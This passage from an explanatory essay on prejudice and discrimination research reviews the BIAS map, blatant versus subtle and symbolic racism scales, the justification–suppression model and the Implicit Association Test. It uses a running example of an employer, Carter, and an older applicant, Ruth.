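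More recent estimates are lower. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018) combined 217 research reports covering 36,071 people. The unique contribution to predicting behaviour between groups was 0.11 for self-report measures and 0.14 for reaction-time tests (covered in a later section). A unique contribution is what one measure adds when the other is already in the calculation. It is usually smaller than a plain correlation, so these numbers don't directly contradict the 0.32. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, included outcomes as different as policy preferences, small gestures and brain activity. Some of these are not unequal treatment, and an average over them may not apply to hiring or any other particular decision.

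### From stereotype to emotion to conduct

Beliefs could still matter a great deal if they produce feelings that lead to discrimination. The stereotype content model, which Fiske, Glick, Amy Cuddy and Jun Xu published in 2002, covers the first step. It proposes that judgements of warmth and competence lead to emotions such as pity and envy. In this model, a group seems warm if its members seem to mean well, and competent if they seem able to act on their intentions. Groups that compete with one's own tend to seem cold, and groups with high status tend to seem competent.

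In 2007, Cuddy, Fiske and Glick extended the model to cover behavior, calling it the BIAS map, for "behaviors from intergroup affect and stereotypes". They classified behavior as help or harm, and as active or passive. Active behavior is deliberate and aimed at the group, while passive behavior takes less effort. Harassing people is active harm, ignoring them is passive harm, and working with a group because it is useful is passive help. In the model, warmth mainly determines active behavior and competence mainly determines passive behavior.

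| How the group seems | Typical emotion | Active conduct | Passive conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | Admiration | Helping | Cooperating |
| Warm but incompetent | Pity | Helping | Neglecting |
| Competent but cold | Envy | Attacking | Cooperating |
| Cold and incompetent | Contempt | Attacking | Neglecting |

Many older people, for example, have retired and no longer compete with younger people for jobs, which makes them seem warm. They have also lost some of the status that their work gave them, which makes them seem incompetent. People don't generally blame them for growing old, so the usual emotion toward them is pity. When Carter pities Ruth, he might carry her boxes, which is active help, but never consider her for promotion, which is passive harm.

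The model also predicts that this should change if Ruth competes with her younger colleagues, for example by applying for a promotion they want. She should then seem colder to them and get less help.

Cuddy and her co-authors tested the map in two surveys with 616 people, including a representative American sample, and two experiments with 350. Emotions were better than stereotypes at predicting how people were inclined to treat groups, and statistically they accounted for much of the link between stereotypes and these inclinations. *The different faces of mental illness stigma* found a similar pattern in a community sample in the United Kingdom. People mostly felt pity for those with Alzheimer's disease and contempt for those with schizophrenia, and their inclinations differed accordingly. The emotions linked stereotypes to every kind of conduct in the map except passive harm, an important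 exception because the model predicts passive harm for older people at work.

Experimental evidence supports the first steps. In 2009, Peter Caprariello, Cuddy and Fiske described an invented ethnic group to participants, varying its status and how much it competed with others. They expected the high-status version to be more competent and the competitive version to be less warm. Participants knew nothing else about the group, so the description must have produced the stereotype.

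The evidence for the full order, from stereotype to emotion to conduct, is weaker. In a survey that asks about all three at once, the same correlations could appear if people disliked a group first and then found beliefs to match. *Emotional relevance and prejudice* provides evidence that emotions can change beliefs. Participants whom the researchers made to feel disgust scored higher on the belief scale of a questionnaire about prejudice against ethnic minorities. Conduct can also come first, as when a firm refuses to train its older staff and then concludes that they are slow.

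Another objection is that most of this research measures what people say they would do, or how they think others treat a group. LaPiere's letters suggest that such answers may not match how people behave. Critics have also questioned whether warmth and competence are the right dimensions, since researchers usually supply them. In a series of studies published in 2016, Alex Koch and colleagues let people sort groups by whatever similarities they liked. The main dimensions were how powerful and successful a group seemed and how progressive or conservative its beliefs were.

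The map is more useful for deciding what kind of mistreatment to look for than for proving what causes it. *The different faces of mental illness stigma* warns that a general measure of discrimination, such as a scale of how much distance people want from a group, can miss much of the variety in mistreatment.

### Why a correlation can be weak

A correlation can be low for reasons unrelated to how strongly one thing influences the other, so a correlation of 0.15 or 0.3 doesn't show that prejudice has little to do with discrimination.

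One reason is unreliable measurement. The more that luck affects either measure, the lower the correlation that researchers observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the conduct measure)

Suppose that dislike of older people and a general tendency to discriminate against them truly correlate at 0.5. The questionnaire measuring dislike has a reliability of 0.8. The researchers observe one hiring decision per employer, which also depends on that day's applicants and the employer's mood, so its reliability is only 0.3. Measurement error then lowers the observed correlation to about 0.24. If the researchers instead average ten such decisions per employer, the average has a reliability of about 0.81 and the observed correlation rises to 0.40. Kurdi and colleagues found that studies in this field regularly ignored measurement error. However,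 an unreliable test is not evidence of a strong link, since the true correlation might also be low.

The correlation is also lower when the question is general and the act is specific. In a 1979 study, which *Attitudes and Behaviour* summarises, Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard asked married women about their attitudes and checked two years later whether they had used the contraceptive pill. Attitudes towards birth control in general correlated with use at 0.08. The figure was 0.32 for attitudes towards the pill, 0.53 for attitudes towards using it and 0.57 for attitudes towards using it in the next two years. Similarly, asking Carter how he would feel about hiring a 61-year-old bookkeeper this spring should predict his treatment of Ruth better than asking him about old people. But more specific questions come closer to asking him what he intends to do, and his answers reveal less about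 a prejudice that might also affect his tenants or his patients.

Social norms and laws can lower the correlation between prejudice and discrimination by making nearly everyone behave alike. For example, 50 of 100 employers might dislike older people, but the law is so strict that only one of those 50, and none of the other employers, refuses to interview Ruth. The only employer who discriminates is prejudiced, but the correlation is just 0.10 because the other 49 prejudiced employers obey the law. If the government stopped enforcing the law and those 49 also refused, the correlation would rise to 1, even though nobody's feelings had changed.

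A correlation between prejudice and discrimination, whatever its size, does not show that the prejudice causes the discrimination. An owner who dislikes older people might hire managers who share his dislike and also forbid them to employ anyone over 55. The managers' feelings would then match their conduct, even if they were all only following the rule. Timothy Fuller, who reviewed research on automatic racial bias, argues that its correlation with biased behaviour is large enough to have serious effects on individuals and groups, but he leaves open whether the bias causes the behaviour.

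The possibility that a better test might predict discrimination more accurately does not help a firm screen its managers with the test it has. If its questionnaire correlates at 0.3 with discrimination, and half of its managers discriminate, then flagging the higher-scoring half will miss 35 per cent of those who discriminate and wrongly flag 35 per cent of those who do not. The firm would learn more by checking how its managers had treated similar applicants.

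## What separates blatant from subtle prejudice

The contrast between blatant and subtle prejudice combines several questions, whose answers often differ: whether a person is aware of the bias, admits it and can control it, whether its tone is hostile, and whether other people can recognise it. If a firm screens its managers with a questionnaire about dislike of older people, it will find only those who know they dislike them and are willing to say so. Such people are the usual example of blatant prejudice, and anyone else with a prejudice tends to be put in the subtle category.

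| | Aware of it | Admits it | Can control it | Hostile tone | Others can recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carter tells everyone that he can't stand older people. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carter dislikes older people but sends them polite rejection letters. | Yes | No | Yes | Only in private | Rarely |
| Carter notices that he flinches when older people come near, and tells a friend. | Yes | Yes | No | No | Sometimes |
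| Carter says that older workers are dears who need looking after. | Not as a bias | Proudly | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Carter tenses up when Ruth walks in and blames a long day. | No | No | No | No | Sometimes |

People may admit prejudice to a friend that they would deny in public. *Changing Prejudice* opens with a 2023 conversation between an Oklahoma county commissioner and a sheriff. One of them talked about beating and hanging Black people and complained that "you can't do that anymore". He evidently knew that the norms had changed, but felt safe saying this to his colleague.

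Fetz and Kroh (2021) point out in *Prejudice in Disguise* that researchers use "subtle" in two senses. Some mean an automatic reaction that a person may not be aware of. Others mean an opinion that people knowingly hold and say aloud, but that listeners don't readily recognise as prejudiced. An opinion survey could detect Carter's view that older workers need looking after, but would miss his tension around Ruth.

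Neither sense implies that the bias is mild. Ruth loses the job whether Carter insults her or writes her a charming letter. *Discriminatory, yet socially accepted?* (Stanke, Kuper and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of workplace studies in which subtle discrimination was about as closely associated with depression, anxiety and job stress as blatant discrimination. These are correlations, and people who are already depressed may notice more slights. But the paper also cites an experiment by Benoit Dardenne and colleagues (2007) in which women did worse on a memory test after exposure to benevolent sexism than to hostile sexism. One possible reason is that an insult is easier to dismiss than an ambiguous remark, which leaves the listener wondering what the speaker meant.

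Susan Fiske divides subtle bias into automatic, ambiguous and ambivalent forms. Automatic bias comes to mind unintentionally, and psychologists try to detect it with reaction-time tests. Ambiguous bias has a respectable alternative explanation, as when an interviewer favours an applicant from his old school and says, perhaps sincerely, that she will "fit in". Ambivalent bias mixes favourable and unfavourable views, as in pity for older people or benevolent sexism.

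These forms correspond to different columns of the table. Automatic bias is subtle because the holder has little awareness or control of it. Ambiguous bias is subtle because it is hard to recognise, and ambivalent bias is subtle because its tone is not plainly hostile. A man who has concluded after careful thought that women need his protection has an ambivalent bias but not an automatic one.

### Dominance, authoritarianism and open hostility

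People who openly dislike one outgroup tend to dislike others too, even when the groups have little in common. Psychologists have mostly explained this with two general attitudes, social dominance orientation and right-wing authoritarianism.

Social dominance orientation is the degree to which a person wants some groups in society to stand above others. Felicia Pratto, Jim Sidanius and two colleagues published a scale for it in 1994. People rate how much they agree with statements, for example that inferior groups should stay in their place or that society should aim for equality between groups. Agreeing with the first kind of statement raises a person's score, and agreeing with the second lowers it. The statements name no particular group.

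In 1981, the Canadian psychologist Bob Altemeyer defined right-wing authoritarianism as a combination of obedience to established authorities, hostility towards people those authorities condemn, and attachment to traditional ways of life. "Right-wing" here means supporting whatever authorities are established, though in Western countries people who score higher on this trait also tend to be more politically conservative.

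The New Zealand psychologist John Duckitt connects the two attitudes to different views of the world. People who see life as a ruthless competition tend to want their own group on top, while people who see the world as dangerous tend to want order and conformity. In a 2008 paper, Lotte Thomsen, Eva Green and Sidanius tested a consequence of this in the United States and Switzerland. People high in authoritarianism were more willing to persecute immigrants who kept to their own ways, while people high in social dominance orientation were more willing to persecute those who assimilated, presumably because assimilated immigrants would compete with them for status. A survey that asked only whether people liked immigrants would have missed this difference.

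In a 2008 meta-analysis of 71 studies, Chris Sibley and Duckitt found that each scale correlated with prejudice at about 0.5. Part of the correlation with authoritarianism may come from overlapping questions, since some versions of Altemeyer's scale include statements about gay people. Neither scale can replace a question about a particular group. Carter could want equality between all groups and distrust every authority, but still dislike older people.

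In 2015, Nour Kteily and three colleagues tested whether people would openly rate another group as less than fully human, which few researchers expected many people to do. They used the "Ascent of Man", a drawing in which an ape-like ancestor becomes an upright modern human, and asked participants to place groups along it with a slider from 0 to 100. In one online sample, Americans gave their own group an average of about 92 and Muslims about 78. Lower ratings predicted more support for treating a group harshly, such as by torturing suspects, even after the researchers allowed for how much participants disliked the group.

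Some participants may have used the slider to call a society backward, or just to insult it, rather than to make a claim about biology. This possibility matters more for whether "dehumanisation" is the right word than for whether the hostility is blatant, since anyone can see what it means to place a group nearer the ape.

Open hostility also varies widely between places. Espelt, Javaloy and Cornejo (2006), in *Las escalas de prejuicio manifiesto y sutil*, classified about 7 per cent of their students in Barcelona as openly prejudiced against North African immigrants. They note that another team, using the same scales, put the figure at 47 per cent among people in the province of Almería, where there had been serious conflict between locals and immigrants. The Almería sample was also less educated, so the conflict may not explain the whole difference.

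### Symbolic and modern racism

By the early 1970s, at least three-quarters of white Americans told pollsters they supported racial equality in schools, jobs and housing, but only about half supported government action to bring it about. David Sears, Donald Kinder and John McConahay argued that a new form of prejudice, which they called symbolic racism, helped to explain the gap. The encyclopedia entry *Symbolic and Modern Racism* describes it as a belief that Black people violate important American values, especially working hard to get ahead.

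Later versions of the theory include four beliefs: that discrimination no longer holds Black people back much, that they don't try hard enough, that they demand too much, and that they have gained more than they deserve. A person can hold all four while sincerely rejecting segregation and any idea of inborn inferiority. McConahay's "modern racism" is a closely related concept with its own questionnaire.

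In 1981, McConahay and two colleagues tested whether people recognised that the modern questions were meant to measure prejudice. White students answered old-fashioned and modern questions, some for a Black experimenter and others for a white one. They gave less prejudiced answers to the old-fashioned questions when the experimenter was Black, but their answers to the modern ones barely changed. McConahay argued that the students did not realise the modern questions could reveal prejudice. A critic could reply that the students correctly saw them as ordinary political questions.

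### Pettigrew and Meertens's scales

In *Subtle and blatant prejudice in western Europe*, a study of attitudes to immigrants, Pettigrew and Meertens (1995) described blatant prejudice as "hot, close and direct" and subtle prejudice as "cool, distant and indirect". They built a ten-item scale for each, in four languages, and used data from seven national samples collected in 1988. French respondents answered about North Africans or Asians, Dutch respondents about Surinamese people or Turks, British respondents about West Indians or Asians, and West Germans about Turks.

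The table paraphrases one item for each component.

| Scale | Component | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | Threat and rejection | 6 | They have jobs that our own people should have. |
| Blatant | Opposition to intimacy | 4 | I would mind having a qualified member of the group as my boss. |
| Subtle | Traditional values | 4 | Other groups worked their way up, and this one should do so without special favours. |
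| Subtle | Cultural differences | 4 | They teach their children very different values from ours. |
| Subtle | Lack of positive emotions | 2 | I have never felt admiration for them. |

Pettigrew and Meertens then sorted people by whether they scored high or low on each scale. "Equalitarians" score low on both and "bigots" score high on both. "Subtles" score low on the blatant scale and high on the subtle one. Pettigrew and Meertens treated the remaining combination, high on blatant and low on subtle, as an error, because someone who openly rejects a group should not object to the milder statements.

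Of the students in Barcelona whom Espelt and colleagues could classify, 61 per cent were equalitarians, 32 per cent were subtles, 7 per cent were bigots, and none had the combination that counts as an error. A single scale of prejudice could produce the same pattern, so this is weaker support for the theory than it looks. If pupils take a test with ten easy sums and ten hard ones, hardly any will pass only the hard half, even though both halves measure the same skill. Likewise, the subtle statements might just be easier to agree with. The students did agree with them more, averaging 33 on the subtle scale and 21 on the blatant one, both of which run from 10 to 60.

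### Whether subtle prejudice is really prejudice

Meertens and Pettigrew asked this question in the title of a 1997 paper, *Is subtle prejudice really prejudice?* The argument that it is can be put in three steps:

1. A person who evaluates a group negatively is prejudiced against it.
2. People who score high on a subtle scale do so because they evaluate the group negatively.
3. An evaluation is still negative if the person expresses it in acceptable language.

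The third premise is hard to deny, since writing a polite letter does not make Carter like Ruth any better. The first premise follows from the narrow definition of prejudice, but it fits some of the items awkwardly. A German who has never admired Turks may feel nothing about them at all, and he may never have admired Germans either. If he regularly admires Germans but never Turks, he at least favours his own group.

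Most of the dispute has been about the second premise. Sniderman and Tetlock (1986), in *Symbolic Racism*, objected that people may give the "prejudiced" answers for political reasons. Someone who thinks the government should not give special help to anybody will agree that Black people should manage without special favours, and would say the same about older workers, farmers or his own family. They also noted that many white Americans overestimated how racially intolerant other white people were. Researchers who infer a hidden motive from an opinion could make the same mistake.

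In *The New Politics of Race*, Sniderman says that only a generation earlier, many white Americans opposed policies to help Black people simply because they disliked Black people. He claims that such prejudice had since become a poor explanation of the politics of race.

The objection also applies to Pettigrew and Meertens's scales, because their items on traditional values are close to those for symbolic racism. Rupert Brown pointed out a separate problem with the items on cultural differences. Members of minorities, and people who want society to respect minorities, may also say that minorities' values and customs are very different. A Turkish father in Berlin who is proud of raising his children differently from his neighbours would get a high score on these items.

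Several experiments can help separate prejudice from political principle by varying the group a question is about. If principle explains people's answers, the group should not matter. In 1991, Sniderman and three colleagues described a laid-off worker to white Americans and varied the worker's race. Conservatives were no less willing to support government help for a Black worker than for a white one, and if anything were more willing. Riley Carney and Ryan Enos replaced "Blacks" with the names of other groups in the standard questions about racial resentment, a later name for much the same idea as symbolic racism. Conservatives gave much the same answers for every group, while liberals were more sympathetic to Black people than to the others. Sniderman and Tetlock would have expected these results. However, someone who thinks every struggling group is lazy could also give the same answers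 for each group, and that consistency would not make the view fair.

Feldman and Huddy (2005), in *Racial Resentment and White Opposition to Race Conscious Programs*, found that the same racial resentment score could mean different things for liberals and conservatives. They asked white residents of New York State about a college scholarship programme and varied the race of the students it would help. Among liberals, racial resentment predicted opposition when the students were Black but not when they were white, and it was more closely related to open prejudice than it was among conservatives. Among conservatives, it predicted opposition regardless of the students' race. They concluded that racial resentment is "not a clear-cut measure of racial prejudice for all Americans".

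Defenders of the concept of symbolic racism have evidence as well. P. J. Henry and Sears published a revised questionnaire in 2002, which Henry describes in *The Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale* as a response to criticism of the earlier items. They reported that it predicted white people's opinions on racial policies considerably better than either old-fashioned racial attitudes or political leanings did. The similarity between the questionnaire and the policy questions weakens this evidence. Someone who says that Black people have had more than they deserve is already close to stating an opinion on policy.

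Sears and Henry avoided some of this problem in a 2003 paper by measuring individualism in different ways. Individualism about Black people, such as the belief that they should rely on their own efforts, had different effects from individualism about women or about people in general. But they also found that symbolic racism was related about equally to racial prejudice and to political conservatism. Sears's theory predicts this because it treats symbolic racism as a blend of the two. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a high score alone how much of each a person has.

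Banks and Valentino (2012), in *Emotional Substrates of White Racial Attitudes*, tried to separate blatant from subtle prejudice by the emotions linked to each. They measured the attitudes of 243 white Americans and a week later asked them to write about things that made them angry, afraid, disgusted or relaxed, without mentioning race or politics. Anger increased opposition to policies such as affirmative action among people high in symbolic racism, but not among those who simply preferred small government. This is good evidence that symbolic racism differs from a preference for small government, but weaker evidence that it is prejudice, because people also get angry when they think someone is breaking a fair rule. The study also had only about 60 people for each emotion.

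A more direct test of the second premise is whether high scorers treat members of the group worse than they treat other people. Three or four weeks after the Barcelona students filled in the questionnaire, Espelt and colleagues had them act as jurors in a simulated trial for rape and murder. For half of them, the defendant was David Torres from Barcelona, and for the other half he was Mohammed Chaib, a Moroccan immigrant. Students who found him guilty chose a sentence between 6 and 60 years. The table shows the average sentences.

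| | David Torres | Mohammed Chaib |
|---|---|---|
| Equalitarians | 19.4 years | 23.4 years |
| Subtles | 21.9 years | 36.1 years |
| Bigots | 23.6 years | 49.3 years |

The three types gave David similar sentences, so a general taste for harsh punishment cannot explain why the subtles gave Mohammed 14 years more. Conservatism is not an obvious explanation either, since the subtles averaged 3.8 and the bigots 4.0 on a scale from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right). The sentencing averages are based on 97 convictions by subtles but only 26 by bigots. The subtles were also more likely than the equalitarians to convict David, which suggests that they were somewhat stricter in general. Even so, the sentences are strong evidence that the subtle scale detected some prejudice among these students. They don't show that every subtle was prejudiced, and the equalitarians showed some bias too, since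 they also gave Mohammed longer sentences.

### One kind of prejudice or two

Subtle prejudice could be real without being a separate kind of prejudice. To study whether it is distinct from blatant prejudice, researchers have mostly used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds sets of questionnaire items people tend to answer in similar ways. If the two are distinct, the ten blatant items should form one set and the ten subtle items another.

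Coenders, Scheepers and colleagues (2001), in *Blatant and subtle prejudice*, reanalysed Pettigrew and Meertens's data and got a different result. They analysed all 20 items together instead of separating the two scales beforehand. Sixteen items, including those on traditional values and positive emotions, formed a broad factor that they called general prejudice. The four items on cultural differences formed a small second factor. General prejudice strongly predicted other relevant attitudes, while perceived cultural differences predicted almost nothing.

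Pettigrew and Meertens (2001), in *In defense of the subtle prejudice concept*, replied that their critics had no theory and had relied on the numbers alone, which led them to a meaningless solution. They said that, when tested properly, their model fitted the data as well as its rival, and often significantly better. They also pointed to replications in ten countries. The complaint about theory has some force, because factor analysis involves choices that the data cannot settle. But a theory that sorts the items in advance should still predict which ones people answer similarly.

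Later results have not matched either side's account exactly. In Barcelona, Espelt and colleagues found that the two scales correlated at 0.76. They also found two factors, but one combined traditional values and cultural differences with several items about threat, and the other combined intimacy with positive emotions. They suggested treating the scales as measures of one prejudice at different intensities. Some of the overlap probably comes from similar wording. One blatant item is that most members of the group on welfare could manage without it if they tried, and one subtle item is that members of the group could be as well off as everyone else if they tried harder.

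Arancibia Martini, Blanco and colleagues (2016), in *RIVEC (Rejection, Intimacy, Values, Emotions, and Culture) Prejudice Scale*, kept the five components but dropped the division into blatant and subtle. In their survey of Chileans' attitudes to Bolivian immigrants, they also replaced the items on cultural differences. One new item was about whether a son would benefit from having a Bolivian classmate with different customs. Someone who thinks Bolivians are very different can give either a friendly or an unfriendly answer to it.

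The number of factors also depends on what researchers ask about. *Is It All the Same?* (Rapp, 2016) used a survey of more than 37,000 people in 20 European countries that included questions on whether some races are born less intelligent or less hardworking. It distinguished four forms of racial prejudice, from a belief in inborn inferiority to discomfort with contact. The terms "blatant" and "subtle" may therefore be better suited to describing how people express a prejudice than to naming two kinds of it.

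### Whether people recognise subtle prejudice

If "subtle" means hard to recognise, researchers can test whether a statement is subtle by asking people how discriminatory it is. Stanke and colleagues gave versions of Pettigrew and Meertens's 20 items to 375 people in Germany from groups that face ethnic or religious prejudice, such as Muslims, Turks and Asians. Each participant read statements about their own group and rated how discriminatory each statement was, from 1 to 7.

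The blatant statements averaged about 5.8 and the subtle ones about 4.7, so the labels were right on average. But one subtle statement, that the group should not push themselves where they are not wanted, scored 6.2, higher than eight of the ten blatant ones. Another, that the group's religious beliefs and practices are very different, scored only 2.8. Most of the gap between the averages came from the four statements on cultural differences, and without them it shrinks from 1.1 points to about 0.35.

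Participants who often heard such remarks rated subtle and blatant statements as similarly discriminatory. They may have learned what people usually mean by the subtle ones, or people who are quick to see discrimination may remember more remarks. Participants also thought that even the blatant statements were fairly acceptable in German society, rating them 4.2 out of 7 on average. This fits poorly with the theory that people express prejudice subtly because society forbids blatant prejudice. However, the researchers recruited volunteers through social media and a university, so the averages may not hold for minorities in Germany generally.

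Fetz and Kroh wrote 24 negative statements about Muslims or Turks, varying the topic and wording. 895 adults in Germany from outside the targeted groups each rated four of them by telephone, from 1 ("not xenophobic at all") to 5 ("very xenophobic"). Respondents found statements about work the most xenophobic, and statements about culture less xenophobic than those about violence. They also gave lower ratings when a statement implied that the group could change. Saying that Muslims need help to adapt to equality between men and women was therefore among the subtlest statements, while saying that Turks are lazy by nature would be among the most blatant. In the study's statistical model, the expected rating rises from about 3.0 for the subtlest combination of topic and wording to 4.2 for the most blatant.

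About 60 per cent of the variation in ratings came from differences between respondents rather than between the statements they read. People who personally cared about being unprejudiced reacted more strongly to changes in topic and wording, while those who mainly wanted to avoid disapproval reacted less. How subtle a remark is therefore depends on the listener as well as the words, so researchers who call a remark "subtle" need to specify which listeners they mean.

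### Holding a prejudice and expressing it

Christian Crandall and Amy Eshleman proposed the justification–suppression model in 2003 to explain why the same prejudice can look blatant in one setting and subtle in another. In the model, a person begins with a "genuine" prejudice, meaning a negative reaction to a group before they do anything to manage it. Suppression is whatever leads them to hold it back, such as a law, fear of disapproval or a sincere belief in equality. Justification is anything that lets them express it without guilt or punishment, such as a belief that the group deserves its treatment. All three shape the prejudice that other people see and that questionnaires record.

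Suppose three employers dislike older people equally. The first says so openly because he works among friends who share his dislike. The second believes that age discrimination is wrong, so she makes herself judge applicants by their test scores. The third keeps quiet until his firm announces that it needs "fresh energy", and then he rejects an older applicant. A survey would probably find blatant prejudice in the first employer and little in the other two, although of those two only the second treats older applicants fairly.

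Crandall, Eshleman and Laurie O'Brien showed in 2002 how closely expressed prejudice follows social norms. One group of students rated how acceptable negative feelings were about each of 105 groups, from rapists to blind people. Another group rated their own feelings about the same groups. The two sets of average ratings correlated at 0.96. This shows which groups people will admit to disliking, but explains little about why one student admits to more dislike than another. Expressed prejudice could also affect perceived norms, because students may judge what is acceptable from what people around them seem to feel.

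Experiments that give people an excuse to discriminate test justification better. Arthur Brief and colleagues published one in 2000, in which students who had completed a modern racism questionnaire chose among job applicants. Without any instructions about race, they recommended a Black applicant 61 per cent of the time, whatever their score. Other students read a memo in which the company's president asked them not to hire from a minority because the new employee would deal mainly with white staff. The figure fell to 37 per cent among students with low scores and 18 per cent among those with high scores. Obedience seems to explain much of the drop, since even low scorers complied, but high scorers used the excuse more. If the researchers had run only the version without the memo, the questionnaire would have seemed unrelated to discrimination.

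Pettigrew and Meertens describe their "subtles" in much the same way. According to Espelt and colleagues' summary, subtles answer like bigots when they have a respectable reason and more like equalitarians otherwise. In Crandall and Eshleman's terms, subtles may have a prejudice that they suppress unless they can justify it.

The model is hard to test because nobody can observe "genuine" prejudice directly. If a person expresses none, a researcher could always say that they were suppressing it, so no result would count against the model. Researchers can test it only by changing a norm or supplying an excuse and then seeing whether people's behaviour changes. The word "genuine" can also mislead. An employer who dislikes older people but rejects that dislike on principle is not merely hiding her real self, because her principles are part of it too.

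Norms can also change outside the laboratory. Crandall and two colleagues asked American students about prejudice against various groups shortly before and after the 2016 presidential election. After the election, students thought people found it more acceptable to express prejudice against groups that Donald Trump had disparaged during his campaign, such as Muslims and immigrants, but not against other groups. Yet the students reported slightly less prejudice of their own against the groups he had disparaged, perhaps because they now compared themselves with a public that seemed more prejudiced. Openly hostile remarks can therefore become more or less common without a change in how many people dislike a group.

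## Automatic bias and the tests that try to measure it

Psychologists have built indirect measures to find prejudice that people hide or have never noticed, like Carter's when he tenses up as Ruth arrives. These tests infer people's attitudes towards a group from how they perform a task, instead of asking them directly. The best known is the Implicit Association Test, or IAT, which Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz published in 1998. Millions of people have taken it on the website of Project Implicit, a non-profit that Greenwald founded with Mahzarin Banaji and Brian Nosek.

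### How the Implicit Association Test works

Suppose Carter takes the age version. Faces and words appear on a screen one at a time, and he sorts each by pressing a left or right key as fast as he can. The faces are young or old, and the words are good ("joy") or bad ("awful"). The test has seven blocks.

| Block | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Young faces | Old faces |
| 2 | Good words | Bad words |
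| 3 and 4 | Young faces and good words | Old faces and bad words |
| 5 | Old faces | Young faces |
| 6 and 7 | Old faces and good words | Young faces and bad words |

In blocks 1, 2 and 5, Carter only learns the keys. The score comes from comparing his response times in blocks 3 and 4 with those in blocks 6 and 7. If he associates youth with good things, he will respond faster when good words share a key with young faces than when they share one with old faces. Half of test takers get the two pairings in the opposite order, because whichever comes first tends to be easier.

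In simplified form, the score is:

D = (mean time for old with good − mean time for young with good) ÷ standard deviation of the person's response times

If Carter averages 850 milliseconds when old is paired with good and 700 when young is paired with good, and his standard deviation is 300, his D is 150 ÷ 300, or 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation adjusts for how much a person's speed varies. If Ruth has the same 150-millisecond gap but a standard deviation of 600, her D is 0.25. The full procedure calculates one D from blocks 3 and 6 and another from blocks 4 and 7, then averages them. D resembles Cohen's *d*, but it divides by the spread of one person's response times instead of the spread of scores among different people.

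Project Implicit calls a D above 0.15 a slight preference, above 0.35 a moderate one and above 0.65 a strong one, so it would tell Carter that his score of 0.5 shows a moderate automatic preference for young people. His score is close to the average of 0.44 that *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) reports on this version for more than a million American visitors. The score is relative, so Carter would get 0.5 if he disliked old people and felt nothing about young ones, or if he liked both and liked the young more.

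IAT scores are not very stable. In a 2020 review, Greenwald and Calvin Lai put the average correlation between two sittings at 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, a third of the people who score above average the first time will score below average the second time. If Carter took the test twice, his scores would typically differ by about 0.3, so on another day his result might well be a slight or strong preference. Kate Ratliff and Colin Smith, who have both worked for Project Implicit, say that nobody should use the IAT to choose employees or jurors, though they defend it as a way to teach people about bias. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack replies on his blog, Replication Index, that if scores are too inaccurate for choosing jurors, they are also too inaccurate to give to individual visitors as feedback.

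### Attitude versions and stereotype versions

Carter took an attitude version of the test, which pairs groups with "good" and "bad" and is meant to measure prejudice. A stereotype version pairs groups with particular attributes, such as old and young faces with words for "slow" and "quick", or men and women with mathematics and the arts. An identity version pairs an attribute with oneself, such as mathematics with "me". Researchers have since adapted this pairing method to look for associations in language models.

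In a Swedish study published in 2011, Jens Agerström and Dan-Olof Rooth used a stereotype version of the IAT to test whether hiring managers associated obese people with poor performance at work. They compared the scores with how those managers had responded to job applications. Managers with a stronger association were less likely to invite an obese applicant to an interview. Most IAT studies take place in a laboratory, and few involve a real hiring decision.

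The attitude and stereotype versions of the IAT do not completely separate feeling from belief. "Slow" is an unflattering word, so someone who dislikes old people might pair it with old faces quickly without believing that they are slow. Talaska and colleagues found that feelings measured by questionnaire predicted discrimination better than beliefs did, but Kurdi and colleagues found no such difference between the two versions of the IAT. One possible reason is that the versions overlap too much.

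The affect misattribution procedure, which Keith Payne and colleagues published in 2005, does not depend on how quickly people respond. Participants who cannot read Chinese see a face for a fraction of a second, then a Chinese character, and say whether the character looks more or less pleasant than average. The researchers tell them to ignore the face. If a participant calls characters unpleasant more often after old faces than after young ones, the researchers infer that the participant reacted negatively to the old faces.

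People who score high on one of these tests often do not score high on the others, which suggests that the tests do not all measure the same thing well. Laukenmann and Calanchini (2025), in *Towards a Process-level Understanding of Correspondence among Indirect Measures of Racial Threat*, found poor agreement between three indirect measures of racial stereotypes.

### What a score might show

Carter's D of 0.5 means he sorted faster when young faces shared a key with good words. Psychologists disagree about what to conclude from that.

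Banaji and Greenwald promoted the IAT in 2013 as a "window into the unconscious", a phrase that Schimmack criticises in Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence* (2025). If they are right, Carter has an attitude that he could not discover by asking himself. The best evidence against this view is that people can predict their scores. In 2014, Adam Hahn and three colleagues described several IATs to students and asked them to guess their results before taking the tests. *Do IAT Scores Explain Racial Gaps* (2019) puts the correlation between predictions and scores at about 0.6 to 0.7. Because these correlations were calculated for each student across the different tests, they show that students knew which of their own biases were larger, but not whether students knew how their biases compared with other people's.

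Ratliff and Smith point out that many people are surprised by their test results, which would be odd if they already knew about their bias. But people may be surprised by the label, since "moderate preference" depends on cut-offs that Project Implicit chose. Some will also be surprised because their score is wrong. Ratliff and Smith themselves say that Project Implicit's talks and teaching materials no longer use the word "unconscious".

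Carter's preference may instead be automatic but known to him. He may notice during blocks 6 and 7 that he keeps fumbling, and realise why. Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick (2022) say in *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures* that most people who take the test notice this. Carter's preference would then be like his flinch when older people come near, which he cannot easily stop but can describe to a friend.

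A score might also reflect what Carter knows about his culture rather than what he feels. *Do IAT Scores Explain Racial Gaps* compares such associations to the one between ham and eggs, which people connect because they often see them together. Carter may have seen hundreds of advertisements that pair youth with health and happiness. In Devine's terms, he might know the stereotype without believing it.

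Knowledge of the culture is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people who share a culture score very differently. Charlesworth and colleagues report that by the end of 2024, American conservatives averaged 0.39 on the sexuality IAT, a clear preference for straight people, while liberals averaged −0.04. Both groups surely know the stereotypes about gay people. The two groups may see different films and news, but they also differ in the same direction when asked directly how they feel.

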